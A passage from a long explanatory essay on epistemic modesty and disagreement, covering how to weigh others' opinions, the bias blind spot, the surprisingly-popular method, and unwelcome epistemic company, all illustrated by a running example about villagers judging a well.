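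Lewis has a fuller answer, and puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He gives little weight to the number of believers, because they didn't form their beliefs independently, or to the philosophers of religion, because the field attracts believers. The more intelligent and better-informed groups tend to be atheist, but some excellent thinkers are religious, so he doesn't go much lower. All of this is reasonable, but Lewis had to think a great deal about religion and religious people to reach his figure. He concedes that in hard cases, choosing and weighing the experts begins to look like judging the question for oneself.

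He suggests some checks that need less knowledge of the subject. We can ask whether the two groups have talked and, if so, whether one then moved towards the other. We can also ask what a third party decided after hearing both sides. In the case of the bomb, the American and German governments both took the physicists seriously.

The residents could listen to the villagers, the people who dig wells in the district and a chemist in the capital, rather than choose a single group. But they would have to estimate a likelihood ratio for each opinion, given the others, by thinking about wells and how people learn about them. Being modest can lead them to assess people as well as the water, but they would still have to use their own judgment for both.

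### Reporting one's own verdict

If everyone deferred to everyone else, nobody would investigate for themselves. Lewis accepts that modest people could become parasites who add nothing to the inquiries they rely on, and that they may be slow to recognise a moral catastrophe such as slavery when most people still approve of it. He replies that they are also less likely to be carried away by mistaken new ideas, which he thinks are more common, though he gives no figures.

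His remedy is to keep two probabilities for a claim. The first is how likely it seems from your own examination of the evidence, and the second is how likely you think it is after allowing for what other people believe. You act on the second but usually tell other people the first.

He explains why with an example. Adam's own figure is 0.8, Beatrice's is 0.4, and a third person, Charlie, also arrives at 0.4. The average of the three is about 0.53. But if Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 out of respect for Adam and reports only that, Charlie will get an average of 0.6. He will have unknowingly counted Adam's opinion one and a half times and Beatrice's only half a time.

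The residents could mislead a neighbouring village in the same way. The test alone makes them 90% confident that the well is safe, and the villagers' fear brings this down to 75%. If they report only the 75%, the neighbours, who have also heard about the fear, might adjust for it again. That would lower the odds that the well is safe from 3:1 to 1:1, leaving the neighbours only 50% confident. The residents could prevent this by saying, "From the test alone, we are 90% confident."

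A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* used simulations to show that deference can make a group slower to reach the right answer. In the simulations, people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each forms an estimate by looking at the cow, then announces a mixture of that estimate and the average of the earlier guesses. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd's average approaches the true weight.

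A group's final average is less accurate when people mix the average so far into the estimates they announce. Suppose a hundred people make equally accurate, independent estimates and speak in turn, and the first announces an unmixed estimate. If the others give the average so far half the weight in their announcements, the final average is about as accurate as the average of 42 independent estimates. If they give it 90% of the weight, the final average is about as accurate as the average of two independent estimates. Yet everyone who speaks late is right to think that the average so far is better than a single look at the cow. They should use it for their own decisions, but announce the estimate they made themselves.

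The two figures also give dissenters a reason to keep working on an unpopular idea. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks he should develop his own view of the economy without regard to the consensus, but carry out the consensus policy if he were made dictator. Lewis also suggests that people who think they have found something the experts missed should show it to the experts and see how much they change their views. If the experts hardly change them, the finding was probably weaker than it seemed. The residents could take their test paper to someone who knows about wells, though few villagers could judge it.

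It may be hard to spend years defending an idea you think is probably wrong. Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, describes a game in which he and his brother estimate square roots in their heads. They are about equally good at it, and when their answers differ he suspends judgment. He and an old friend are also about equally good philosophers, but when they disagree about philosophy he still believes he is right.

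Everett thinks both reactions are rational because people have two aims. Someone who has to act needs to know what is most probable, and should count everyone's testimony. Someone who wants to understand a subject, or contribute to it, has to work from the evidence and arguments alone. He concludes that people can hold two kinds of belief about the same claim. For example, he can believe, as a matter of probability, that his friend is as likely to be right as he is, and still hold the opinion that his friend is wrong.

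Everett considers the simpler idea that philosophers could develop theories without believing them. Some scientists already work like this. A company researcher, for example, can test a drug without expecting it to succeed. But he doubts that most people could defend a theory well, or put up with years of ridicule, unless they believed it. Galileo could not bring himself to treat the motion of the earth as a hypothesis, even though the Church authorities encouraged him to.

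This explains well why stubborn people can be useful, but it doesn't make their conclusions more likely to be true. Everett admits that it is odd to say someone both believes and doesn't believe something. Lewis's two figures avoid this, because one is about what a person's own evidence supports and the other is about what is true. The residents can argue for their test as hard as they like at a village meeting, but they should use the 75% when they decide whether to give the water to their children.

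## How a minority could know that it reasons better

Mira needed to know how often she and Tom are each right before she could work out how far to trust her judgment over his. The three residents don't have such figures for themselves and the rest of the village. They believe they judge water better than the other villagers do, but people in a dispute usually believe they are the better judges, and they often reach that belief through a circular argument.

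### Dismissing people because they disagree

A resident who argues that the water is safe, and that the villagers are therefore wrong about it and can be ignored on the subject, is relying entirely on the claim that the villagers dispute. A villager could use the same argument against the residents. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, points out that this kind of argument would even let someone with no expertise dismiss a large number of experts.

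His Independence principle rules out the argument. When you decide whether someone's opinion should change yours, you have to judge its reliability without relying on the reasoning behind your own. So the residents can't use their belief that this well is safe to show that the villagers are bad judges of it, though they can use other things they know about the villagers.

Kelly objects that this makes people ignore good evidence. In his case of the two people who arrive at 0.2 and 0.8, the evidence gives the first an excellent reason to think the second has made a mistake, but the principle stops her from using it.

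Christensen replies that the evidence still counts. His principle is about how to respond to a disagreement, and someone can do that properly after misreading everything else. If both people move to 0.5, the second still has a belief that the original evidence doesn't support, so the two are not equally reasonable. A bystander who read the same evidence correctly and then heard both opinions should end up below 0.5, because the first person's 0.2 would confirm the bystander's reading. The first person can't count her own 0.2 as confirmation, because that would count her reading twice.

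This answers the charge that the principle makes the evidence irrelevant. The principle still has a drawback, because the person who was right moves a long way from a figure that her evidence supported. Christensen accepts this because the other person's opinion was misleading evidence, and being misled by evidence is not unreasonable.

### What the principle allows

Suppose you do a simple addition several times, on paper and with a calculator, and get 17 each time. A friend who has apparently been just as careful says the answer is 13. You should stay confident in your answer. The natural explanation is that 13 is wrong because the answer is 17, but this looks like the circular argument again.

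Christensen (2018) thinks in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* that you have a better reason. Two people who both checked a simple sum this carefully would hardly ever disagree, so one of you was probably careless, confused or joking. You know that you weren't joking and that you feel clear-headed, but you don't know this about your friend. You could have worked this out before you saw the sum. This reason relies on facts about how you reasoned, without assuming that your reasoning was correct.

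Two critics, Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving, offer a harder case. You are taking a multiple-choice test that contains decoys, wrong answers designed to look right. You are about to choose C when you notice that C comes from counting a 2 twice, so you choose A. Your friend, who is as good at these tests as you are, chooses C. Arsenault and Irving think you can dismiss her answer simply because she counted the 2 twice.

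Christensen tests this by adding to the exam an equal number of questions whose *correct* answer looks like a decoy. Now, when you have rejected an answer as a decoy and your friend has chosen it, she has been right half the time. You have the same mathematical argument against C as before, but you clearly can't dismiss her any more. So you were entitled to dismiss her on the first exam because people who seem to have spotted a decoy on that exam are usually right, not because of the argument.

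The residents may feel that they have seen through the story of the spirit in the same way. That feeling gives them reason to trust their own judgment about the water only if people who see through such stories are usually right about water.

### Independent grounds for trusting yourself

The best evidence that a minority reasons better is its record on questions since settled by a laboratory or another means both sides accept. Disagreements are the most useful part of that record. If the residents are right about 80% of wells and the village about 60%, independently, the calculation used for Mira and Tom implies that the residents should win about eight in eleven of their disagreements. But eight wins in eleven would be only about three times as likely if those figures were correct as if the two sides were equally good, so a small village may not have enough settled disputes to show which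 side reasons better.

Better access to evidence is another ground for a minority to trust its own judgement. In an example of Kelly's, someone who knows the historical evidence for the Holocaust meets a denier who is ignorant of much of it. Kelly thinks the person can dismiss the denier only by relying on how strongly that evidence supports the conclusion that the Holocaust happened. Christensen answers that the person can dismiss the denier because they have studied the history, or visited a museum, and the denier has done nothing similar. He contrasts this with two weather forecasters who have the same data and equally good records. If one expects rain and the other doesn't, neither can dismiss the other by pointing to the data, even if the data do favour rain.

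In the village, each side has a reason to trust itself on the part of the question it has evidence about: arsenic for the residents, and who fell ill for the villagers.

Training can also be evidence of better reasoning, if people with that training do better on this sort of question. But it doesn't seem to make people good at noticing their own faults. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, cite studies in which forensic experts considered bias a problem among other forensic experts but saw much less of it in themselves.

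Finally, the residents could listen to how the villagers reason about something else, such as whether to move the market to another day. If the villagers ignore awkward facts about the market, they may do the same about wells. Their belief in spirits is similar evidence, because the residents' doubts about spirits didn't come from the test kit. But that belief is better evidence of how the villagers explain things than of how often they are right.

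Once the residents have a good independent reason to think they reason better, they can conclude that the villagers are wrong. Christensen describes two friends whose almanacs disagree about the population of Barcelona. If the almanacs are equally reputable, neither friend can use one to discredit the other. But if one publisher pays school students to collect its figures from random internet discussions, the owner of the better almanac can trust it and conclude that the other is wrong.

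### How people rate themselves

People who have no such record tend to judge their reasoning by how it seems to them. In three surveys that Pronin, Lin and Ross reported in *The Bias Blind Spot*, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport.

Mandel and colleagues repeated this with 1,057 people in two experiments. In the first, 653 people read descriptions of seven biases, such as the tendency to take credit for successes and blame circumstances for failures. They rated how well each description fitted them and the average participant, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). The mean rating was 4.20 for themselves and 4.73 for the average participant. They then read that most people rate themselves as better than average, and had to predict what ratings accurate, objective measures would give them.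 Fifty-eight percent thought those ratings would match their self-ratings.

The gap may come partly from how researchers ask the question. Participants had just read that people in general have these biases, so they had good reason to say that the average participant has them, but they had no such information about themselves. Consistent with this, 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale, and participants' self-ratings varied more. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the two others they tested.

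Being clever doesn't seem to make people better at this, so it may not help the residents. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich asked people to rate how prone they and others were to well-known errors of reasoning, such as outcome bias. They also collected the participants' scores on college entrance exams and other measures of thinking ability, and tested them for some of the errors. Participants rated others as more prone than themselves to every error on the list, and the gap was larger among those with higher scores. But the size of a person's gap was generally unrelated to how many of the errors they made. A later study of social biases, by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues, did not find that people with higher exam scores had larger gaps.

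The New Yorker reported the 2012 study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid", but the forum post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that the paper describes most biases as weaker in people with more cognitive ability. The study's narrower finding matters more to the residents. If people who think they are less biased than others do no better on tests of bias, then thinking so has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The residents may well be less biased than their neighbours, but they can't tell from their own impression.

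Intelligence seems to be little help against myside bias, the bias that matters most in a dispute. People with this bias favour their own opinions when they look for evidence and weigh it. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on it in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and concluded that its strength has very little to do with how intelligent a person is.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

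People tend to think an argument is better when they agree with its conclusion, so the residents could misjudge the villagers if they go by the quality of the villagers' arguments about the well.

Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, asked 152 Americans how far they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. The participants then rated one 75-word argument for or against each claim on a six-point scale. Some arguments were good, some included a point that supported the opposite conclusion, and some relied mainly on the fact that a celebrity, politician or organisation agreed.

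Participants could tell the good arguments from the bad ones, rating them on average 0.79 points above the inconsistent arguments and 1.45 points above the appeals to authority. But each step on the seven-point belief scale also changed the rating by about a third of a point, so someone at one end of the scale rated the same argument almost two points higher than someone at the other end. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, reported an experiment in which the effect of belief was about two and a half times as large as the effect of quality.

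These comparisons depend on how bad the bad arguments were and on selecting people with the most extreme opinions. Still, they show how the circular dismissal can recur unnoticed. A resident who has listened to the villagers' arguments and found them terrible may believe this is an independent reason to distrust the villagers, when the arguments sound terrible partly because she disagrees with the conclusion. She could ask how the same argument would strike her if it supported her side, but it would be safer to judge the villagers' reasoning on a subject about which she has no opinion.

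People also judge someone's reasoning without seeing any argument. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo showed 238 Americans a series of invented characters and told them only how true or false each character rated a claim on a scale. Participants still rated how competent the character would seem and whether the character had considered the facts carefully. The distance between the participant's opinion and the character's did not predict these ratings well on its own. Other factors also mattered, such as how extreme the participant's own opinion was.

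### Dissenters who know less than they think, and dissenters who do their homework

The residents are a minority, and some minorities have a poor record of judging their own knowledge. In five studies on issues where scientists largely agree, Light, Fernbach and colleagues compared how strongly people opposed the consensus with how much they knew and how much they thought they knew (*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, 2022). Across seven issues, as well as COVID-19 vaccines and measures such as wearing masks, the strongest opponents knew the least. They also believed they knew the most, according to PsyPost's *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (2022). Light thinks this may be why attempts to teach people the facts have had disappointing results.

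Light and colleagues chose issues where the experts agree, so the dissenters in their studies were people who reject expert opinion. Their results don't show that dissenters in general know less than the majority. The three residents disagree with their neighbours, who are not experts on water. Supporters of science can also be more confident than they should be. According to *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, people with strong attitudes for or against science tend to be confident that they understand it, whether or not they do.

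Many people who are wrong do careful work, so this may still apply to the residents, even though they bought a kit, followed the instructions and wrote down the results. *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* (Porter, 2024) collects studies of people who believe contrarian theories, Porter's term for theories that conflict with the accepted account. One study found that such people held workshops on how to gather and evaluate raw figures. In another, they seemed to look for evidence and assess it more often than people who believed the accepted account. A third found that people who deny that climate change is a serious problem often understand how it works better than people who think it is serious.

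The last finding seems to conflict with Light's, but the two may be about different people. Those who run workshops on data are probably not typical of survey respondents who oppose vaccines. The majority also has less reason to study the subject. Most people who accept the official account simply trust the experts, as Porter notes, so a dissenter can easily know more than they do and still be wrong.

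Porter gives three explanations of why people believe contrarian theories. Some people have bad intellectual habits, such as gullibility, some make a mistake on a question that would take teams of specialists to answer, and some trust a person who is deliberately misleading them. People could discover only the first of these problems by examining their own habits honestly. A resident who is careful, open-minded and diligent could still have trusted a manufacturer who lied about the kit.

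So the residents' diligence is weaker evidence than it seems to them. It suggests that they read the kit correctly, but it doesn't show that the kit was any good.

### Being right about everything

If people disagree with the same opponents on many subjects and think they are right every time, they have to explain why the other side is always wrong. Joshi argues in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything* that supporters of the two main political camps in the United States have no good explanation.

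He uses a survey in which 406 people said how far they agreed with nine claims about subjects such as abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and carbon taxes. People's answers were correlated, even though most of these subjects seem to have no logical connection. The correlation between supporting a higher minimum wage and thinking that the police unfairly target African Americans was 0.44, about the same as the correlation between height and weight among male students. A single left-to-right scale accounted for 44% of the variation in all the answers.

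Joshi contrasts this with a hard physics quiz. Physicists would mostly give the same answers because they know the subject, while everyone else would guess and give scattered answers. On questions with two options, the guessers would get about half right. The only cluster of opinion would be around the truth. In politics there are two clusters, and if one camp is right about nearly everything that divides them, the other must be wrong about nearly everything. Ignorance can't explain that, because someone who guessed on nine unrelated yes-or-no questions would get them all wrong only once in 512 times.

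A single error can make a person wrong about many related things. An engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every landing calculation that uses it wrong. But it is hard to think of one error that would make someone wrong about abortion, the minimum wage and carbon taxes. Joshi concludes that people who hold all the opinions of one camp should be less confident in them, because they have probably picked them up from their side or seen only part of the evidence.

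A camp would be consistently wrong about unrelated questions if it disliked a reliable camp and adopted the opposite of whatever that camp said, a possibility that Joshi's physics quiz leaves out. Some people surely do form opinions this way. But each camp can say this about the other, so it doesn't help anyone tell which camp they belong to. Joshi also cites experiments by Geoffrey Cohen in which people's attitude to a welfare policy depended almost entirely on which party supported it. The participants denied that their party's position had influenced them, but thought party positions would influence other people, especially their opponents.

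The argument is weaker against people who think the other side is only slightly worse than chance, or who agree with it about many things. The residents could check how far it applies to them by listing their disagreements with the village. If they disagree about the well but agree with their neighbours about when to plant and which bridge is unsafe, they have nothing to explain. If they reject every traditional belief they come across, including ones they have never looked into, something other than evidence is probably causing them to do so, and it may also have affected how readily they trusted the kit.

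### From "they are wrong" to "I am right"

A minority that correctly finds fault with the majority may still have little reason to trust its own alternative. In the forum essay *“Other people are wrong” vs “I am right”*, Buck Shlegeris describes repeatedly making the mistake of trusting his own alternative for this reason. When he was younger, he thought many common opinions were stupid, and he still thinks so, but he now believes the opinions he held instead were confused too.

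For example, he once argued against calling the police about bicycle thieves, and he still thinks many of the replies were bad. But he now believes that tolerating theft is very costly, because everyone has to spend money on things like locks. He was right that other people's economic ideas were poor, but he was too confident in his own libertarian ones. He thinks he was much better at finding holes in other people's arguments than in his own.

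The residents risk this mistake because the story of the spirit is easy to refute. Suppose half the wells in the district are unsafe. Before testing, the residents should think this well has a 50% chance of being safe. Showing that no spirit lives in it leaves the chance at 50%, because that removes an argument that the water is bad without providing one that it is good. Only the kit can justify raising the figure to 90%. If the residents became more confident that the well was safe each time a villager said something foolish about spirits, they were treating the weakness of the villagers' argument as a test of the water.

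Shlegeris also noticed that people are often bad at explaining why they believe things. Several times he looked for the best arguments against doing something unusual, found only bad ones, did it and regretted it. This suggests giving received wisdom some weight even when its defenders cite a source that seems extremely unreliable. He doesn't think received wisdom should usually decide the matter, because groups select their ideas by a crude process, and if something is bad there is normally an argument that shows it. That seems too hopeful about a village that lacks the equipment to find the argument. If a well contained a little arsenic, for example, the villagers would need a laboratory to explain what was wrong with it.

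### Finding a correct minority in the votes

All of these grounds require finding out about the people on each side. It would be useful to be able to recognise a well-informed minority from the opinions alone.

Confidence is not a reliable sign of better reasoning, although people who know the answer ought to be surer than people who are guessing. In a study published in 2012, the psychologist Asher Koriat paired people who had separately answered the same two-choice questions and took the more confident person's answer. This worked well on questions that most people got right, but it made the results worse on questions that most people got wrong, because those who gave the common answer were more confident even when it was incorrect. A villager who is certain about the well may be certain because everyone else's experience and memory suggest the same thing.

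In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose also asking people how others will answer. Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. A minority knows that the capital is Harrisburg. The two groups were about equally confident in the experiment, so weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped.

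People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who said no expected to be outnumbered, because they knew about Harrisburg but could see why others would choose Philadelphia. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the share of people who said it. "No" was more popular than predicted, so the method picks it. The researchers call such an answer "surprisingly popular".

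Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would if it weren't. Nobody is sure whether it is, so their predictions of the share who will say yes fall between 60% and 90%. If it isn't the capital, 60% will say yes, which is below the average prediction. A majority will say yes in either case, but the share will be lower than the average prediction only if yes is the wrong answer.

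Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method using only votes and confidence could always find the right answer, even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Their proof compares two questions. The second is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. With suitable invented figures for what people know beforehand, the votes and confidence come out identical:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
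|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of how many will say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Someone who saw only the first three rows would have to give the same answer to both questions, and would get one wrong. The predictions distinguish the two questions, because more people than predicted say yes to Columbia and fewer than predicted say yes to Philadelphia.

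The researchers tried the method on 490 questions. Besides state capitals, these included general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged as benign or malignant, and the prices of modern artworks. The method made 21% fewer mistakes than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also gave their confidence, it made 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

Majority voting can turn a reasonable assumption into a mistake, as it did with the artworks. Most art is cheap, so someone who doesn't recognise a work will sensibly guess that it is worth less than $30,000. When an artwork was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals said so only 10% of the time. Each vote reflected the same knowledge that most art is cheap, so adding up the votes counted that knowledge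 many times. The new method in effect chose "more than $30,000" once about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

The researchers who devised the method produced these results, and some of their questions suited it. Every question about capitals asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, which invites the Philadelphia mistake. On those questions, the method made 48% fewer errors than the majority. The researchers chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority would get about half of them wrong, but the improvement was only 14%. People mostly predicted that others would divide about evenly on those questions, so their predictions gave the method little information. In the researchers' simulations, which drew questions at random, a simple majority was already right 86% of the time.

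Prelec and colleagues say that the method finds the answer that best fits what people know, so it can also fail when what they know is incomplete or misleading. People who want a particular answer to win could dishonestly predict that few others will choose it, though the researchers describe a payment system that rewards honest predictions.

The method can also pick the wrong answer in the village. Suppose 197 of the 200 adults say that the well is unsafe and expect everyone to agree, while the three residents say that it is safe and correctly expect no one else to agree with them. The average prediction for "unsafe" is almost 100% and the actual figure is 98.5%, so "safe" is the surprisingly popular answer. But in the laboratory story the well contains arsenic. The proof that the method works assumes that people know roughly how opinion would divide if the well were safe and if it were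 not. The 197 expect everyone to call the well unsafe whether or not it is, so any dissent would make "safe" surprisingly popular, even if it came from three people whose kit can't detect arsenic.

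## When people who reason badly share your conclusion

Now suppose the kit does show arsenic. The residents are 90% confident that the well is unsafe, and the whole village agrees with them because of the spirit. The calculation is the same as for disagreement. If villages shun 60% of unsafe wells and 20% of safe ones, the fear is evidence that the well is unsafe, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the residents' confidence should rise from 90% to 96%. They should become less confident only if villages shun safe wells more often than unsafe ones.

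Many people feel that bad company counts against a belief. When some wicked men praised the Greek philosopher Antisthenes, he said, "I am sadly afraid that I must have done some wicked thing." Blanchard's *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company* begins with this story and argues that such discomfort is sometimes reasonable. Unwelcome epistemic company are people who share your belief but whose reasoning or morals you think are bad. Blanchard notices that people readily use such company against their opponents but seldom think it matters to their own views.

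### Four worries

In Blanchard's main example, you haven't read much about refugees and crime in the United States, but you follow the news a little. You are in favour of admitting more refugees, yet you find yourself believing that they commit more crimes, on average, than citizens. Then you meet a white nationalist who believes the same thing. This could worry you in four ways:

- Falsity: if white nationalists are usually wrong about such matters, their agreement is evidence that the belief is false.
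- Malfunction: they may have generalised from sensational crime stories, and you may have done the same.
- Vice: racism may attract people to this belief, and you may be more racist than you think.
- Implication: the belief may help to justify keeping refugees out, which the white nationalist has noticed and you haven't.

Moral worries can arise even when a belief is true. Blanchard imagines an academic in 1930s Germany whose antisemitic colleague Fred searches meticulously for faults in the work of Jewish colleagues and pays little attention to anyone else's. The academic finds that he agrees with Fred's criticisms of all of them. Since Fred's criticisms are accurate, his agreement is evidence that the academic is right, but also that the academic has been choosing whom to criticise for antisemitic reasons.

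Even if a vice makes people very likely to hold a belief, most people who hold the belief may not have the vice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of people are racist, and that 90% of racists and 30% of other people hold the belief about refugees. Someone who holds it then has about a 14% chance of being racist, which is nearly three times the average but still well below half.

Blanchard concludes that unwelcome agreement always gives you at least a weak reason to doubt or recheck your belief. But he also says that Osama bin Laden's belief that the sky is blue poses no problem at all for anyone else who believes it, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

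He also thinks that agreeing with people who reason badly is less worrying than disagreeing with your equals. For any truth, some people will believe it for bad reasons, so meeting them is less surprising than finding that someone who reasons well has got the answer wrong.

### Levy's test

In *When Is Company Unwelcome?*, Levy (2020) looks for a rule that separates the refugee case from the blue sky case. He first proposes that other people's agreement counts against your belief when they hold it because of the qualities you object to in them. Suppose Liu thinks eggs keep longer in the fridge and learns that the leader of a white supremacist militia agrees. The leader's racism has nothing to do with his opinion about eggs, so Liu has no reason to worry.

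Jo has more reason to worry. She thinks lockdowns against COVID-19 will cause more deaths than they prevent, and she knows most people who agree with her are vocal supporters of Donald Trump, whose views she rejects. They may believe it because they care too little about the deaths of old people, and perhaps she does too.

This idea gives the wrong answer for Seanan, who read in *Newsweek* that a certain drug treats COVID-19. She then learns that Trump's followers believe in the drug because he promoted it, out of a loyalty she dislikes. This gives her no reason to doubt her own belief, because they would have believed in any drug he promoted, and she formed her view before hearing of his endorsement. Nnedi, by contrast, is new to the country and believes in the drug because Trump recommended it. When she learns that the others who believe him do so only because of values she finds reprehensible,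 she has a reason to doubt her source.

Levy therefore proposes a test with two parts. Unwelcome company counts against your belief if you have grounds to suspect either of the following:

1. Their belief expresses the qualities that make them unwelcome.
2. Your belief may have come from the same process as theirs, and that process is unreliable.

The belief about refugees meets the first condition because it may express racism. Even if you reached it on your own, an unconscious prejudice may have influenced you, or other people's prejudice may have influenced which crimes you saw on the news. Neither concern applies to vegetarians who hear that Hitler was one of them, though Levy mentions a campaigner who wrote a book to deny that he was.

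The first condition is too broad for the village case. The villagers' fear expresses their belief in spirits, but that doesn't discredit a test paper that changed colour. Levy can reply that people with strong independent grounds may ignore who agrees with them. But the villagers' superstition should trouble the residents only if something like it affected how they read the kit. That is possible, because the residents had to compare a stain with a chart. If they grew up hearing that this well was cursed, they might see arsenic in a faint stain that they would have called clean at any other well.

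### Often wrong and reliably wrong

Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, argues that sharing a conclusion with people who reason badly rarely gives anyone a reason to lose confidence in it. To answer the worry that their agreement suggests the conclusion is false, he separates unreliable people from anti-reliable ones. Someone who predicts coin tosses correctly half the time is unreliable and tells you nothing about the result. Someone who is always wrong is anti-reliable, and is as useful as someone who is always right, because you can bet on the opposite.

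Piovarchy thinks we overestimate how many people are anti-reliable because we notice ignorance most easily when a question has many possible answers. If you ask someone who knows nothing about politics to name the presidents of twenty countries, they will probably get none right. If you instead give them one name for each country and ask whether it is correct, they will get about ten right by guessing, and would get all twenty wrong only about once in a million attempts. After seeing them get every open question wrong, we mistakenly expect them to do the same on the yes-or-no questions.

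Blanchard seems to make this mistake himself. He imagines a person who gets 95% of simple sums wrong, and suggests that their agreement that 35 + 15 = 50 is perhaps some evidence against it, though far too weak to matter. It is more likely to be evidence in favour. This person gives the right answer 5% of the time. If 50 were instead one of a hundred equally tempting wrong answers, they would give it less than 1% of the time. Their agreement favours 50 by a likelihood ratio of about 5. It would count against 50 only if there were fewer than 19 equally tempting wrong answers.

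He gives a better example, a calculator that often makes the mistakes people commonly make. Suppose you calculate tips correctly 90% of the time and otherwise make one common mistake. The calculator makes that mistake 60% of the time and is otherwise right. If it gives the same answer as you, the chance that you are right falls to 86%.

When there are many possible answers, you can also easily do better than someone by contradicting them. In an example from Piovarchy, Peter predicts that a die will land on 3. If you say it won't, you have a five in six chance of being right, but you would have the same chance if you denied a number picked at random.

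Even if Peter were so anti-reliable that his picking 3 ruled it out, the chance of each other number would rise only from one in six to one in five. If Steve, a forecaster with a good record, gives 4 more than a 20% chance, you would do better to follow him when betting on a single number. An anti-reliable person is most useful when only one answer is wrong. In Russian roulette, for example, someone who always picks the loaded chamber would show you which one to avoid.

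People can also seem anti-reliable because we remember our disagreements with them. Joshi notes that if one group is reliable and another merely unreliable, the unreliable group will be wrong about most questions on which they disagree. Suppose the residents are right about 80% of wells and the villagers guess. The villagers will be right only 20% of the time when the two groups disagree, but both will be right 80% of the time when they agree, as often as the residents are on their own. A resident who remembers only the disagreements will think the village's support is a bad sign, when it isn't evidence either way.

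### Why few people are reliably wrong

A person can be wrong about nearly every yes-or-no question only by responding to the evidence as consistently as an expert does, but in the opposite direction. Piovarchy thinks this usually happens only when the person opposes a reliable source. He imagines a university security guard called Charles, who hears many scientists speak and believes the opposite of whatever they say because he thinks they are part of a conspiracy. Someone who can't go to the talks can learn about science by reversing Charles's opinions, but the knowledge comes from the scientists. Few people know someone like Charles but have no way to find out what the scientists said.

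Someone with different values can look anti-reliable too. A left-wing Australian who knows nothing about the candidates for the US Supreme Court might reasonably take Trump's choice of a judge as evidence that the judge is bad. On Piovarchy's account, the Australian dislikes Trump's aims, and Trump is good at finding judges who share them, so he isn't making mistakes about judges.

The wording of a question also affects whether a group gets it wrong. Suppose refugees commit somewhat less crime than other people. White nationalists will answer yes to "Do they commit more?", which is wrong, and no to "Do they commit the same amount?", which is right. Someone who reverses their answers will get the second question wrong. The nationalists could get both wrong only by believing that refugees commit more crime and also the same amount. Piovarchy adds that anyone who knows enough to choose the right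 question probably no longer needs the nationalists' answer.

This is a good argument against the existence of people who are wrong about everything, but people can be anti-reliable about one kind of question without opposing anybody. Piovarchy allows that some questions commonly mislead people. Most of those who called Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania did so because it is a famous city, not because they were contradicting an expert.

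People could misjudge wells in the same way. Suppose that in one district the wells with arsenic have clear water, most of the others have cloudy water, and villagers think spirits live in cloudy water. They might shun only 30% of the wells with arsenic and 60% of those without it, a ratio of 0.5. Their fear of this well should then lower the residents' confidence that it contains arsenic from 90% to about 82%. But the residents would have to compare many wells to discover this.

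Piovarchy quotes the philosopher Alex Worsnip on an odd consequence of treating a group as anti-reliable. Suppose a quarter of the population is wrong so often that their believing a claim is evidence against it. Then the claim is less likely to be true if everyone believes it than if that quarter rejects it and everyone else believes it.

Suppose 50 of the 200 villagers judge independently and are each right about wells only 48% of the time. If those 50 join the others in calling the well unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe are about 3,000 times lower than if all 50 had called it safe. This result is consistent, and it would be correct if the figures were, but an effect this large is a good reason to demand a long record of mistakes before counting anyone's agreement against a claim.

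Piovarchy gives a similar example about a convention for people who believe in alien conspiracies. If their belief were evidence against the existence of aliens, a visitor could become steadily more certain that aliens don't exist just by meeting more attendees.

### Faults that you might share

Piovarchy accepts that sharing a belief with people who reason badly can sometimes reveal a fault in your own thinking. Suppose you believe that none of your friends like you, and you know that depression often makes people believe this. Depression is fairly common among people like you, so you should consider whether you are depressed before you trust the belief. But if you see a red apple, you needn't check for a hidden red lamp making it look red. Such lamps are uncommon, even though people fooled by one would also think their apples are red.

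On his view, you should lose confidence if you learn that you have misjudged how common an unreliable process is among people like you. Learning that drunk people overestimate their own attractiveness gives a sober person no reason to doubt what they see in the mirror. If you have already allowed for how common depression is, meeting another depressed person who feels friendless should not change your mind again.

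White nationalists may therefore be the wrong people to think about in the refugee case. You can be fairly sure that you aren't one. You might well have an unconscious bias, but to judge how likely that is, you need to know how common such biases are among ordinary people who watch the news. A white nationalist's open prejudice is little evidence of that. Meeting a white nationalist may still remind you that you could be biased, but Piovarchy points out that things that aren't evidence can do this too, such as a picture of W. K. Clifford, the philosopher who thought it wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

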